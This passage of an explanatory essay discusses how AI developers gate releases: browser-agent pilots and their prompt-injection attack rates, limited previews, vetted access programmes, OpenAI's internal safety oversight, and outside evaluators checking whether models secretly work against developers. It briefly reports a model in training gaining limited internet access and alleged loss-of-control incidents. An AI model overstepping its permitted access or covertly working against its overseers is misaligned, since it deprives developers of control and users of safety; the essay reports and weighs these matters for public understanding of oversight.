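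Gradual expansion helps a little more. If Anthropic measured the rate of real attacks at each step, it could stop expanding when the rate rose. That requires enough time between steps for attackers to notice the product. For GPT-5.6, 13 days would have been short even if the preview had included the people most likely to attack it.

### Who takes the risk and who has to wait

Someone who joins a pilot accepts a risk so that the developer can reduce it for later users. Anthropic told its testers about prompt injection, published the 11.2% attack success rate and let them withdraw Claude's access to any site. But a pilot user's inbox contains messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part. In an interview with Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared harm from unreleased models to a test flight that crashes onto people who weren't passengers.

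Willison argues that a developer shouldn't take this risk until the protection is complete. Anthropic replies that other companies are already launching browser agents, so work on defences is urgent and its findings can help everyone who builds one. It has also conceded that a 1% attack success rate is still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. The disagreement is partly about what people would do without the pilot. A careful pilot may reduce the total harm if they would otherwise use a less protected agent from another company, but it adds a new risk if they would otherwise keep doing their email themselves.

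During the limited preview, around 20 companies could work with GPT-5.6 for 13 days while their competitors could not. The delay was short, but with a more powerful model or a longer preview it could become a serious commercial advantage, and a government that helped choose the partners would also be choosing who got that advantage. Before the launch, OpenAI said that it believed in broad access and planned a general release within weeks, and it followed that plan. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, described the same period as a postponement over possible cybersecurity risks.

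For some abilities, developers limit access on purpose. A model that can find software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Giving defenders access first allows them time to fix the worst flaws. OpenAI runs a programme for cyber defence, called Daybreak, and one for life sciences, called Rosalind, both open only to people it has vetted. The benefit depends on choosing the right people, and small organisations that need the help may find it hardest to qualify.

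### Can a developer judge its own gate?

A developer that has spent months on a model has an interest in judging it safe to release. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. Its later commitments make a repeat less likely, but the Safety Advisory Group still consists of OpenAI employees, and the company's leadership can overrule it. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to publicly announce the change and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

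OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September 2026 it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. These decisions set OpenAI back, so the gates are more than a formality. But they don't show whether OpenAI's standards are high enough, because outsiders rarely see the models that narrowly passed.

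That November, OpenAI brought in four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Around the same time, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

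Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics consider the outsiders' access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's Slack messages. She argues that conversations with staff reveal problems an assessor wouldn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

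An Apollo team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the conditions Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms protect against quiet suppression better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement would. Apollo examines and reports, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

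Honest assessment doesn't remove competitive pressure, because a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both agree about the danger. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, citing the competitive disadvantage of its own pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Before building a more powerful system, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring of the model's behaviour.

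OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure for setting the thresholds. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so developers could use it to tell when a model has become capable enough to need a stricter review, but not whether the model passes that review. They would still have to agree on what counts as reliable monitoring and let someone else check it. Otherwise, each developer would still decide whether its own models pass, even if they all used the same threshold.
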